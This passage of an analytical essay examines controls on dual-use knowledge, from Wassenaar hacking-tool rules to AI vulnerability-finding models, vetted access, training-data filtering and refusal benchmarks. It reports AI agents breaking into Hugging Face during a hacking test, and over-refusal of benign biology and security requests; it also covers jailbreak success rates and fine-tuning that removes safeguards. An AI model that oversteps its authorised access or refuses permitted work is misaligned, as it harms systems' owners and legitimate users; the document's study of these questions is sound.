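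In *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention*, a statement to the treaty's annual conference, Ghionis (2025) warned of "creeping legitimisation", in which AI gradually makes practices at the edge of the ban seem normal. Defensive mapping could become an example. If every government may search for new nerve agents to protect itself, a weapons programme can do the same search and describe it as defensive. Protective research on Schedule 1 chemicals already raises this problem. The treaty deals with it by limiting each country to one tonne of these chemicals and inspecting the facilities, but has no equivalent limit for predictions.

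## Hacking tools and vulnerability research

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some let an outsider read a computer's files or take control of the computer. Such a mistake is called a vulnerability, and a program that uses it is called an exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about yet, so no fix exists.

Attackers and defenders look for vulnerabilities in the same way. Both study a program until they find a fault, then must determine whether it matters, because many faults are harmless. The most convincing proof that a fault matters is a working exploit. Their work differs only afterwards, when the attacker breaks into someone's computer and the defender reports the fault to the program's maker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user asking an AI model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user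 may want to repair the code or to break into a system that runs it.

Companies also hire penetration testers to try to break into their networks and report how they did it. The testers use much the same tools as criminals, but their work is legal because the company has agreed to it. A contract can prove this permission, which makes it easier to check than a chemist's intentions. However, nobody can tell from the tool alone whether its user has permission.

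### The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an export-control agreement among 42 states. Members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods, and each member licenses exports under its own laws. Issues in Science and Technology's *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope* explains that the arrangement began in 1996, after the end of a Cold War system directed at communist countries. The arrangement covers both the listed items and knowledge about them. China is not a member, and Russia often blocks consensus.

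Controls on knowledge can lead to prosecutions over ordinary research. A Norwegian court sentenced a professor to eight months in prison for giving four Iranian doctoral candidates access to a scanning electron microscope, a common laboratory instrument that Norway classifies as dual-use. A higher court acquitted him, but the case had lasted four years and ended his academic career.

Wassenaar's members turned to hacking tools after the Arab uprisings of 2011. Protesters who entered an Egyptian state security building that year found an offer to sell the government FinFisher, spyware marketed by the British-German company Gamma. In 2012 researchers found the same product in messages sent to Bahraini activists. According to Export Law Blog, Britain proposed a control on "intrusion software". Members adopted it in December 2013. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing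 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* describes the control's target as surveillance tools popularly called "state trojans" or spyware.

By definition, intrusion software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter the way a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside. Debuggers, which programmers use to find faults, and a few other common tools are exempt.

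Members controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did not restrict the software itself, because every copy can be different and a traveller with an infected laptop might have broken export law by crossing a border.

Access Now, a digital-rights group, attributes some of the confusion that followed to the definition being separate from the controls. Anyone who read only the definition would think that every exploit needed a licence. But researchers also rightly objected that the definition describes what software does and ignores whether the computer's owner has agreed, so it fits an exploit written to prove that a flaw is real. Notes on how to exploit the flaw therefore count as knowledge for developing intrusion software, whether the researcher sells them to a spyware company or sends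 them to the people who can fix it.

### The US proposal of 2015

In May 2015 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed rules to put the entry into US law. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence to export the listed items to any country except Canada. The bureau said these items included penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

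Officials would have looked favourably on exports to most foreign offices of US companies and to the governments of four close allies. But they would normally have refused a licence for anything that had or supported zero-day capabilities. Applicants might also have had to hand over parts of their source code. The bureau admitted it did not know what effect the rule would have, and asked companies whether it would harm their legitimate research.

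The proposal could have made it harder to report a flaw privately than to publish it. A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed a licence to send the company a private explanation of how to exploit it. She could have posted the same explanation online without a licence, because export rules generally exempt published information, but criminals could then have read it before the company fixed the flaw.

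The bureau received almost 300 comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) reports three main objections: the entries were too broad and described the intended products inaccurately, they placed a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and the control on knowledge "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". Members of Congress also objected. The bureau abandoned the proposal, and in 2016 and 2017 the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the text.

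This was an unusually good outcome for a rule on techniques, because the people it would have affected explained the problem before it took effect. Tuberculosis researchers, by contrast, learned how US officials would interpret the ban on dangerous gain-of-function research only when NIH suspended their grants. Governments that had already adopted the 2013 entry could not avoid its problems by hearing objections first.

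### The 2017 exemptions and the US rule

In changes published in December 2017, Wassenaar members reworded the controls on hardware and software to refer to "command and control", which describes spyware operators' systems more accurately than the original text. They also exempted products that only deliver basic software updates.

The most important change for researchers was an exemption from the control on knowledge. It covers information exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure", meaning reports to the people responsible for fixing a flaw, and for "cyber incident response", meaning help in dealing with an attack. The researcher in Texas could now write to the German company without a licence. The exemption depends on why people share the information, not on whether the technical details are safe or dangerous.

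The US rule of October 2021, which took effect in March 2022, depends even more on who receives a tool and for what purpose. It lists the tools, but an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets companies export them to most destinations without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover countries under the strictest US controls. It also excludes many government customers in a wider group of countries, and some private customers in countries such as China and Russia. But private customers there can still receive tools for disclosing flaws or responding to attacks.

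An exporter also loses the exception if he "knows or has reason to know" that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's authorisation. This resembles the purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but customers are not inspected after the export. In May 2022 a final rule tightened the terms for certain government customers in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception for "Cybersecurity Items"* (2022).

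The bureau estimated the rule's burden from exports in the existing product categories that the rule amended. Of 980 shipments in 2020, 120, or about one in eight, went to countries where the exception would not normally apply. If the 2015 proposal had covered the same shipments, all but those to Canada would have needed a licence. The comparison is rough because those categories include other products, but it shows how much narrower a rule can be when officials judge the customer as well as the tool. The United States adopted this approach more than eight years after the original entry.

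### The effect on spyware companies

There is little evidence that the controls restrained the companies they were meant for. Access Now cites Britain's decision to control Gamma's exports, but Britain told the company in 2012 that its FinSpy spyware needed a licence, a year before the Wassenaar entry existed. Britain relied on older controls on encryption, which FinSpy contained.

In 2015 someone leaked the internal files of Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan, which revealed sales to Sudan and other repressive governments. In 2016 Italian officials revoked the broad export licence they had given the company. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, which had taken over FinSpy, with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. The company had already shut down. A licence requirement can give governments a way to punish a seller, but in both cases the damaging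 information came from leaks and outside investigators, not from the licensing system.

Licensing also doesn't stop sales that the government wants to go ahead. Israel is not a Wassenaar member but follows its lists, and its defence ministry licensed exports of Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Several customers used it against journalists and dissidents. The United States responded in November 2021 by restricting American exports to NSO, a measure that targeted the company instead of its technology.

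Nobody knows how often companies decided against a sale because they expected to be refused a licence, but the visible record suggests that the 2013 entry hindered researchers, or threatened to, more reliably than it stopped spyware. A spyware company can get a licence if its government is friendly, while an independent researcher may be unable to afford legal advice on whether she needs a licence.

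### AI models that find flaws themselves

Export controls were based on the assumption that finding serious vulnerabilities took rare expertise. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find them better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, mostly without human guidance. One was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

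Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything comparable.

Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to such tools. If 200,000 need access, the roughly 200 organisations that had it in June were about 0.1% of the total.

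OpenAI reached a similar point on 1 September. Its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, have a "Critical" level for models that could cause the most severe harm, and GPT-6 Astra was the first model it placed there for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It can find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severities in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
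2. Given only a high-level goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

In tests led by experts, OpenAI's Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working exploits. OpenAI still released it, with safeguards that make the public version refuse advanced cyber requests. The company initially gave a small group of testers access to its fuller abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them.

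In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An 8.5% failure rate would be too high for a model at this level if refusals were the only protection, since a determined attacker can keep trying. OpenAI therefore also screens requests with separate programs and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

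### How the companies check applicants

Anthropic and OpenAI run their models on their own computers, so they can see how customers use them and withdraw access from anyone who misuses them. The biologists who tried to share the H5N1 details with selected readers would not have had this control, because a reader can copy a paper and pass it on, and the sender can't take it back. The companies' programmes began within months of the decision to restrict the models, whereas biology still had no working system after four years.

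Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
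| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID, a paid account and a description of the work, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details and confirm that they have certain security measures, partly because a stolen account would give a thief the same abilities. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must also prove it has a security programme and give evidence of its skills, such as professional certificates or published research. The team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every new application for the highest tier together with the US government.

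OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing attacks, while Red is for advanced testing and research. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely. Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

The checks show who applicants are and what they have done before, but are weaker evidence of what they will do once approved. Anthropic therefore generally requires customers in the programme to let it retain their data and look for misuse. An approved tester could still ask for an exploit and use it on a system outside the agreed test. The work is legitimate only if the system's owner has permitted it, and neither company can easily verify that permission for every request.

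Vetting customers also does not protect against a model that misbehaves without a malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI now treats unauthorised actions by a model as a separate danger and monitors Astra for them.

### Which defenders are left out

Independent researchers have found many important flaws, but they can't apply for the most permissive tier at either company. Anthropic lets them use its Mythos models for defensive work, but not for penetration testing or exploit development. In September, OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced abilities through Daybreak Blue, which individuals can join. At the end of November, Astra's standard safeguards still applied to Blue users unless their organisation was also approved for Red, which individuals could not apply for.

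Small companies face a harder test than established ones. A penetration-testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's middle tier with one recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Without either, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and produce evidence of recent work, so an honest new firm may still fail. By contrast, members of Project Glasswing moved to the highest tier without seeking new approval for current models.

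Anthropic may also turn organisations away because of where they operate or whom they serve. It considers whether a government could compel an organisation to share its access, and is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. This is reasonable because state agencies that had bought their tools legally committed many of the worst spyware abuses. But a security company that protects a police force from criminals may struggle to get approval for the same reason.

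An applicant whom OpenAI rejects may have little recourse. In August 2026, OpenAI told users that it did not allow retries or appeals after a failed verification and that its support staff could not explain the result. It also removed some individuals' access because of its own technical error and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants reapply after seven days. Courts can review the refusal of an export licence in some circumstances, but most applicants have no right to such a review when a company refuses to serve them.

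Both companies try to help defenders who have less money. OpenAI offers subsidised access to nonprofits, operators of critical infrastructure and open-source maintainers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security and made the model available inside a product that looks for flaws. Such products may be a better way to reach small organisations than vetting each one, because customers can receive a list of repairs without being able to direct the model.

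The US government has also restricted access by nationality, with much cruder results. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model just released to the public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. American defenders therefore lost access too. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 again by August.

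### Legitimate work that the safeguards block

In April 2026, security researchers found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had begun refusing work it had accepted a few days earlier. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that these researchers included people who analysed vulnerabilities and developed exploits. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, a senior product manager said the company was being deliberately conservative and that the safeguards might divert some legitimate security work (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

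The best figures concern three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often each one answered requests tied to advanced security work, such as developing exploits:

| Version | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| Standard GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, available with Daybreak Red | 95% |

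A defender approved for Blue would have received only about five more answers per 1,000 such requests. OpenAI may have intended this, since Blue is for more routine defence. The figures show how strict the company's limits were, but not how many of the refused requests came from people with good reasons for asking.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many requests it has refused by mistake. OpenAI admitted before Astra's release that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and might block work not obviously related to cybersecurity. Anthropic warns that even approved users may find permitted work blocked. To count mistaken refusals, a company has to know what each user was trying to do, and it lacked that information when it refused.

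The harm from a mistaken refusal also varies. A programmer who wants a routine check of her own code can usually get it from the public models. Someone investigating an attack in progress may lose hours to a refusal while the attacker is still inside the network, and an application that takes two days to approve would come too late. Hospitals and utilities therefore have good reason to seek approval before they need it, though the smallest are the least likely to have heard of these programmes.

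### What defenders can do with the delay

Delay is more useful here than it was for nuclear weapons, because defenders can use the time to remove the danger. Once a company repairs a flaw and its customers install the update, an attacker who later gets an equally capable model can't exploit that flaw on their machines. Giving software makers the model a few months before everyone else could therefore have lasting value.

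In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating only three months later, although the two companies' tests are not directly comparable. Anthropic also loosened its restrictions. In April only about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model, and six months later an individual with a passport and a paid subscription could apply to use one.

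The faster defenders can make repairs, the more they gain from those months. Shevlane and Dafoe argued for openness about software flaws on the assumption that makers could usually fix them within weeks. By early June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about two months. Anthropic now considers finding flaws the easier part of the work. The delays come from checking that each flaw is real, telling the right people and installing the repair. For much open-source software, the right people are a few volunteers.

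## Dangerous knowledge in AI models

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns from a very large collection of text. If that text includes hazardous biology, the model may learn it and explain it to anyone who asks. According to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

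A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, or leave the material in and make the model refuse certain questions. Refusals are quicker to add and adjust, but anyone who downloads the weights of an open-weight model can undo them by training the model a little further (fine-tuning).

### Five levels of biological data

Some models learn from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements instead of ordinary text. A model trained on how mutations change a virus might help someone design a vaccine or make the virus more dangerous. In 2025, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on such data at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on early safety rules for genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) then proposed five Biosecurity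 Data Levels (BDLs), based on what a model could learn from each type of data.

| Level | Data covered, in general terms | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open to anyone |
| BDL-1 | Genetic and structural data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with usage logs and download limits |
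| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics among animals | Users with a verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people | Approval for each use, in a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms | As for BDL-3, with screening beforehand |

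In the secure environments for the top two levels, researchers would send their programs to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY, a British system, already handles health records this way. Users could not copy the data and pass it on, which was a problem that defeated redaction of the H5N1 papers. But a trained model can retain much of what it learned, so the proposal would bar researchers from exporting the raw weights of models trained on the most hazardous material. A laboratory could therefore build a useful vaccine-design model but be unable to run it on its own computers.

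The rules would apply only to new data. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, using criteria such as the virus family, the traits they planned to measure and the amount of data. A local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and an independent Pathogen Data Board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to a neutral body. Like nuclear Restricted Data, the most sensitive measurements would be restricted from the moment they existed, although approved researchers could still use them.

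Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to apply the rules to all scientists, including those without government funding. This would close one of the gaps that the horsepox project exposed, though it would cover a laboratory in Canada only if Canada adopted similar rules. Such a law might face a constitutional challenge like the one to encryption licensing in *Bernstein*, but the proposal's deadlines and appeals might help it survive.

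During a significant outbreak, the government would lift restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible. This is sensible because health officials everywhere need the data quickly. But the release can't be undone, and the viruses most likely to qualify are those that have just been shown to spread.

The proposal has two weaknesses. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier US policies for asking scientists what was "reasonably anticipated", yet they define each of their four restricted levels by what a model is "reasonably anticipated" to learn from the data. They leave the Board to turn these definitions into objective rules. The restricted levels also cover only viruses, so data on anthrax bacteria would be at BDL-0. The proposal describes its categories as preliminary, but this gap resembles the one in the old list of 15 agents.

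More fundamentally, the levels are based on the assumption that a model needs closely related data to acquire an ability. Measurements of how mutations affect a virus sit near the top of the scale because genetic sequences by themselves seem to reveal much less. But Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will grow and spread. If larger models can do this generally, the proposal's strictest controls will apply to the wrong data.

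### Filtering text before training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the best public test of removing hazardous material from a model's training data. Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned such material, and several hundred steps of fine-tuning are generally enough to undo them. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that had never learned the material would be harder to corrupt.

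The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two words from a list associated with biological threats. About 92% of the documents passed without being flagged. In the second stage, a small language model classified each flagged document by whether it concerned hazardous biology or merely used the same vocabulary. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

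They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered text. For all the filtered models, they screened the main body of text with the word list alone and removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the total. They compared the two methods on more specialised text used in a final phase of training. The word list alone removed 9.4% of these documents, while both stages together removed 5.0%, so the second stage cleared nearly half of what the word list had flagged. This is a rare direct measurement of how much harmless material a crude rule on information catches, although the second stage can also be wrong.

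O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with questions about knowledge that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. They discarded many of these because a model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer. When the filtered models assessed each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions they still scored lower than the unfiltered model, but by less. Filtering did not appear to lower their scores on common sense, reading comprehension or 53 subjects outside biology.

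The protection also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards could resist. But the whole attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and a determined attacker could continue. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect that such a person would struggle to find enough good training material. The harmless texts and questions they used had cost another team over $200,000 to assemble. If they are right, filtering a model's data and restricting access to the same data elsewhere would reinforce each other.

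Filtering didn't stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. A model that can search the web could use what it finds in the same way. The researchers reply that a person with a search tool could find the same papers without the model. This is reassuring if the person needs only a single fact, but less so if they need the model's help to understand the paper.

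Another safeguard, circuit breaking, was better at stopping models from using supplied text. It alters a finished model so that hazardous topics disrupt its internal processing. Combining it with filtering worked better than either alone, but all of the defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the answer in the prompt.

A company that runs its own models might be able to make use of this weakness of filtering. It could train a model without the hazardous material, then connect it to a database of that material only for vetted scientists. Those scientists would still get the help they need, while other users could extract much less, even with clever prompts.

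Researchers who removed toxic language from training data did not get the same durable protection, probably because a model can be offensive without knowing precise facts. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about hazardous biology, hoping that misinforming a model would make it safer than filtering alone, but found no convincing benefit. Their models were small and weaker than others of the same size, so the experiments don't show how well filtering would work on the largest models, which learn far more from the text that remains.

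### The viruses missing from Evo 2

A developer has already made this choice with Evo 2, a large biological model. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (*Nature*, 2026) reports that the model learned from 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. It can predict the effects of mutations and write new genetic sequences, and anyone can download it. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* explains that its scientists left out pathogens of humans and other complex organisms because of possible ethical and safety risks. In practice they excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, so they also left out harmless viruses of insects and crops.

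The exclusion worked, at least at first. ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 did no better than chance on certain tasks involving the excluded viruses. When testers tried to make it produce proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random". ESM3, a protein model whose developers had removed viral data, also did noticeably worse on tests about viruses.

Those failures also hinder useful work. Evo 2 became poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people, which a health agency would want to know about a new variant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that scientists used protein models during the Covid-19 pandemic to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. Useful and harmful uses overlap almost completely here, because the same prediction could help someone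 design a vaccine or a weapon. But the loss was confined to one branch of biology, and Evo 2 still performs well on the genes of people, plants and yeast.

The loss was also partly reversible. Researchers including some of the team behind the Biosecurity Data Levels fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses absent from its original training data. It improved at modelling human viruses and showed a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape immunity. Testers have also often got ESM3 to reproduce the kinds of hazardous proteins its developers had excluded.

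A vaccine laboratory with skilled programmers can therefore restore some of what it needs, and so can an equally skilled attacker. The exclusion mainly affects people who can use a model but not retrain it. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, it shrinks but does not eliminate the group of people whom open release could make dangerous. Open release is common in this field. A survey of 57 leading biological AI tools, cited by Chan and colleagues, found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

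### Facts that no document states

Removing every document that states a dangerous fact may not be enough, because other documents can imply it. For example, people pieced together the hydrogen-bomb secret from public sources. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a language model could make similar inferences during training, without anyone asking it to.

In one experiment, researchers invented names such as "City 50337" for five real cities. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on thousands of statements giving the distance or direction between an invented name and a known city. City 50337 was Paris, and one statement gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. No statement identified any of the five. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not guess from a close neighbour, and made the distances slightly inexact.

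They then asked which city each name stood for. The model answered correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning, and could often pick out a food typical of the city's country. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt and asked for an immediate answer, even though it had combined the same kind of evidence during training.

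A filter that inspects documents one by one can't reliably stop this, since each distance is harmless and none mentions the secret. A developer could remove the hints as well, but would have to guess which ones mattered and would lose more useful text each time the filter was widened. The breadth of the *Deep Ignorance* filter probably helped. It removed documents about a whole area of biology, and the models' chance-level scores suggest that they reconstructed little from the rest.

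Treutlein and colleagues cautioned that the models were unreliable on harder problems and had learned from thousands of examples designed to teach one hidden fact, whereas hints in ordinary training data are scattered among irrelevant material. They thought models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. But GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, and today's models are far more capable than either.

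Later work has found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to make inferences about examples they see later. It also discusses research by Betley and colleagues in which models could describe the behaviour they were learning without being told what it was. Nobody appears to have shown a model inferring a seriously hazardous fact in this way, so the danger is plausible but unproven. The danger grows as models get better at reasoning, an ability that also makes them useful to scientists.

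### Which questions models refuse

When a model already has dangerous knowledge, its developer can train it to refuse questions or screen them with a separate program. Outsiders can measure the errors by asking questions whose correct treatment they have decided in advance. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, did this with 542 prompts written by 15 experts. They divided the prompts into three groups:

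- 249 concerned the small body of knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, which models should refuse to almost everyone.
- 149 concerned other dual-use research, which models should discuss only with verified scientists.
- 144 were benign, and models should always answer them.

The team gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. A panel of three other AI models judged whether each reply contained what the user had asked for. If it did, it counted as an answer even if it included warnings.

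The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398 restricted prompts. The strictest, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, also refused about 34 of the 144 benign prompts, answering only 76.3% of them. This is over-refusal, in which a model rejects a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, but many of these also refused very few of the restricted ones.

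The mistaken refusals clustered near the boundary between harmless and harmful questions. Ten of the 24 benign themes deliberately covered subjects such as virology and biosafety, where a harmless question can sound alarming. A student asking about ordinary cell biology would therefore be refused far less often than the 76.3% figure suggests. The people most affected are those with good reasons to work near the boundary, such as biosafety officers and virology teachers. Anthropic's models also refused more conceptual questions, as well as requests for practical help, than other developers' models did. In Bostrom's terms, they seem to guard against idea hazards as well as data hazards.

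Results from another model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, show that a developer can refuse more dangerous questions without refusing many more harmless ones. The model refused 45.5% of the restricted prompts in May 2026 and 73.5% in July, while its score on benign prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points. Almost all the July refusals came from a filter outside the model, which had produced none in May.

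The bell curves from the invented research agency allow a rough comparison of these results. If the restricted and benign prompts follow bell curves of equal width, the two error rates determine how far apart a model's safeguards place the groups.

| Model | Restricted prompts refused | Benign prompts answered | Implied distance between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% | 2.5 |
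| Gemini 3.1 Pro, May | 45.5% | 98% (assumed) | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, July | 73.5% | 98% (assumed) | 2.7 |

On these assumptions, Google's filter made dangerous and harmless prompts easier to tell apart, which a stricter cutoff alone could not have done. By July the two models seem to have distinguished them about equally well and to have differed mainly in their cutoffs. The estimates are sensitive to the assumed 98%, and changing it by one point moves the distance by up to about 0.3. Harmless questions vastly outnumber dangerous ones in ordinary use, so even a 2% error rate could affect many more honest users than attackers.

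Companies can quickly loosen or tighten these limits. Marshall and colleagues retested four models after a few weeks and found that two had become more permissive, by about 12 and 15 percentage points. A scientist who relies on a model, or an official who relies on its safeguards, may therefore have no warning that the limits have changed.

### When another model will answer

A refusal does little good if the user can ask a different model. Marshall and colleagues found that a single publicly available model answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts, and that six models together answered 388 (97.5%). Only the other ten prompts met with consistent refusal from all 52 models.

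This is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. The test recorded only whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct or would help anyone do harm. Many of the most permissive models were older, smaller or open-weight, and less capable than the strictest ones. But the test used no tricks to get round refusals and asked only one question at a time, so a persistent user might get more from the strict models than the test did.

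Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on a minimum set of subjects that every leading model refuses. If they all did, an attacker would gain nothing by switching models. The proposal is hardest to apply to open-weight models, none of which refused more than 47.1% of the restricted prompts. Even if their developers agreed, nobody could recall the copies people have already downloaded.

A common standard could also repeat the same mistake everywhere it is used. One theme, which the paper leaves unnamed for safety, accounted for more than 40% of the restricted prompts that the four strictest models answered when they should have refused. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that theme.

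The middle group of prompts depends on vetted access, which the leading companies now offer for cybersecurity, but Marshall and colleagues say nobody has deployed it systematically for biology in AI models. They point out that scientists may share their credentials and that universities differ in how well they supervise research. Until a reliable vetting system exists, a developer has to give a vaccine researcher and an anonymous stranger the same answer.

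### Novices in the laboratory

Controls on data and answers protect most if a lack of knowledge is what holds back would-be attackers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use language models. These were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests) switched off.

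Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The work used a type of viral vector common in gene therapy. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols and no help from staff. They had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at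 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

The researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A factor below 1 would mean that the models lowered the chance of success. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

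The trial is good evidence that hands-on skill matters. Both groups had access to a vast amount of information, and 94% of the participants still failed. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model, perhaps because videos show people how to do things with their hands. The models also often made mistakes, recommending the wrong materials for one of the tasks. These results fit the earlier point that secrecy helps least where readers could not have used the information anyway.

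But the trial measured only what language models add to the open internet. Everyone in it had internet access, and a group with neither might have done much worse, so the trial doesn't show that knowledge is unimportant. Nine of the 153 participants finished within eight weeks, five of them without any AI, so it doesn't show that the task is out of reach for novices either. An organised group could recruit more people, give them more time and keep those with talent, although it would also have to equip a laboratory and obtain a dangerous starting point without attracting attention.

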